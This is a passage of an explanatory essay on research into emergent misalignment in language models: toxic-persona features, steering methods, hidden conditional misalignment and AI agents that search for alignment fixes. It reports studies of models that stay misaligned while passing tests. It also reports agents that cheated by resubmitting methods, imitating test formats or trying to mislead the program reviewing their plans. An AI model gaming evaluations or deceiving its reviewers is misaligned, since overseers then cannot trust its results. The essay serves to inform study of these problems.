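To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to describe GPT-4o's activity with 2.1 million features, and compared the activity before and after harmful training. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on their test questions, then increased each one directly to see how the model's behavior changed. Ten had especially strong effects on misalignment.

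The strongest of the ten was a feature they named "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues propose that the model had already learned from internet text to represent malicious characters, and that the harmful training made it act like one. This would explain why so few examples changed the model's behaviour so much, since the training only had to bring out a character the model could already represent.

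In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Adding a single feature to an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned them almost to normal. The team then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found many stories about villains and domination, as the theory predicts.

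*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea of a general switch to an evil character. The researchers recorded how a model represented 822 test questions before harmful training, and measured how far each question was from the average training example. After training, the model gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. This average uses the most predictive layer for each combination, though many other layers showed a similar pattern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activity before training could help predict its alignment scores afterwards.

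Li and colleagues then tested whether a fix for one misaligned model works on another. From a model trained on insecure code, they extracted the direction in its activity that separated misaligned answers from others. Removing that direction from a second model, trained on bad medical advice, made the second model more misaligned, although removing its own direction helped. Rewriting the training examples in a different format with the same content, such as turning medical advice into computer code, cut the rate of misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

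These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Steering experiments show that a feature can produce or suppress bad behaviour in a particular model, but not that every kind of harmful training works through the same feature. A model might use familiar malicious characters after training on bad advice, and something partly different after training on insecure code. Li and colleagues' distance measure predicts where the bad behaviour will appear but doesn't explain why it takes the form it does. More than a year after discovering the effect, researchers could control it in many models and partly predict it, but they hadn't agreed on its cause.

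### Repairs that hide the problem

Reversing emergent misalignment required much less understanding than explaining it. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on about 200 harmless examples, and it stopped giving misaligned answers to their test questions. Harmless examples worked even when they had nothing to do with alignment.

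Mixing harmless examples into the original training also seemed to help. Betley and colleagues report that in Wang's experiments the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), however, found that models trained on such mixtures could be misaligned without appearing so. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed the standard tests at every proportion of insecure code. But it gave misaligned answers when an instruction made the conversation look like a programming task, and it gave more of them the more insecure code it had been trained on.

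This also raises a doubt about the 200-example repair. Wang and colleagues' test questions covered subjects such as health, dangerous activities and opinions about humans, but had no programming category. A repaired model could have passed while remaining misaligned in programming tasks.

Knowledge of the internals did help with detection. In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic-persona feature became more active before their tests detected any misaligned answers. A developer could watch for this increase while training a new model, but it would reveal only the kinds of misalignment that involve the feature, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that some kinds may not.

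### Steering by internal features

If researchers understand a model's features, they should also be able to use them to control what it does. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this approach with simpler ones. They tried to make two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, bring each of 500 concepts into their answers to unrelated requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean:

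overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by repeating the concept while ignoring the request.

| Method | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model in words to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights on examples | 0.615 |
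| ReFT-r1 | Learns a direction in the model's activity from labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average difference in activity between text with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Turns up the feature labelled with the concept | 0.165 |

Prompting requires no knowledge of the network, and it scored more than five times as high as turning up features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap was partly due to the features' labels, which were written by software and often described particular words instead of broader ideas.

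Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling the features differently. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where people tag their own posts, and matched each tag to the feature that was active most consistently in posts with that tag. With these labels, steering by features did about as well as LoRA in several subjects, though still not as well as prompting. Because they selected the best matches, the result does not show how well a typical feature works, but it does suggest that poor labels explained much of the low score in *AxBench*.

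Prompting also has an advantage for some kinds of change, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Asking a model to write about baseball is an easy way to get it to do so, but nobody would expect a misaligned model to become trustworthy because someone asked it to.

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, addresses such changes. The researchers instruct a model to behave in an evil way, then in a kind way, and subtract the average activity in one case from the average in the other to get a vector for the trait. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting such vectors, while the model is answering or during training, changes the amount of emergent misalignment.

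In one version, the researchers add the evil direction during the harmful training and remove it afterwards. While it is there, the training pushes the weights less in that direction, so the finished model changes less. Knowing something about the internals let the researchers prevent a harm that prompting alone wouldn't prevent. But someone had to know that the trait was worth watching for, and Li and colleagues' results are a reason to check that a direction found in one setting works in another.

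### AI agents that search for fixes

A more ambitious approach is to give the whole search to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in other models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and saw its scores and one another's results before trying again.

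The agents' target was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each test:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Training that raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, achieves half of the possible improvement. For each fault, Chen and colleagues combined these shares from three to five tests using a geometric mean. Shares of 50%, 50% and 0% have an ordinary average of 33%, but their geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving some scores and ignoring another. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

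The best methods reduced all ten faults. For every fault, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a trial run with only one test to optimise, the improvements did not generalise, so using several different tests was important. This would be expected if selection improves only what the tests measure.

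The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. The people spent up to eight hours on each idea and never saw a result, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and kept the best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the comparison unequal, and treat their finding mainly as evidence about how many promising methods agents can supply.

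The agents succeeded without explaining the models they were fixing, but they drew on earlier research. When the team removed the survey of that research, the agents' progress on flattery fell from 29.4% of the possible improvement to 20.7%, though this comes from a single run of each kind. For disguised harmful requests, the agents combined ordinary training with editing the direction in a model's activity that controls refusal. Interpretability researchers had discovered that direction a few years earlier, and the agents used this partial explanation of the network without adding to it.

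The team also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would improve its score. Others imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Only one reached the top three for its fault, and the team excluded all 39. But Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

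In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best set of about 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had searched specifically for data that would improve the score on this audit, so the comparison is weak evidence about faults outside the ten.

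### Measurable goals, visible harms and reversible changes

The cases differ less in how much people understood than in what they could measure and undo.

| Change | Could people measure the goal? | Could they see the harm? | Could they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing genes from a bacterium | Yes, by its growth | Yes in the laboratory medium, not elsewhere | Yes, by going back to stored cells |
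| Adding NR2B to mice | Yes, with learning tests | Only after someone tested inflammation | Not in the same animal, though drugs can block NR2B |
| Deep brain stimulation for tremor | Yes, often at once | Mostly | Mostly, but not the surgery |
| Images that drive neurons | Yes, by recording them | Little harm to expect | Yes, by removing the image |
| Training a model on insecure code | Yes, by checking the code | Only in answers to unrelated questions | Yes, by restoring the old weights |
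| Automated fixes for known faults | Yes, with several tests | Only in the abilities tested | Yes, by restoring the old weights |

Every case had a measurable goal, partly because researchers seldom attempt or publish a change when they can't tell whether it worked. The successes are therefore poor evidence about goals such as better judgement, where people disagree about what counts as an improvement.

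Being able to undo a change helps only if someone notices that it was a mistake. Betley and colleagues could have gone back to the original GPT-4o, but to notice the problem they first had to ask their programming model about something other than programming. The owner of a copied brain would have the same difficulty noticing a mistake.

Understanding was most useful for finding and preventing harms. Researchers learned from it that NR2B might affect pain, and Wang and colleagues used it to identify a warning sign to watch during training. It contributed less to the improvements themselves, which came mostly from trying many changes or from more training.

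Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that people can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in much of the remaining work on AI safety, nobody can reliably judge the results. Automated research on those problems could contain serious mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and still produce a convincing case that a system is safe, even if none of the agents doing the research was trying to deceive anyone.
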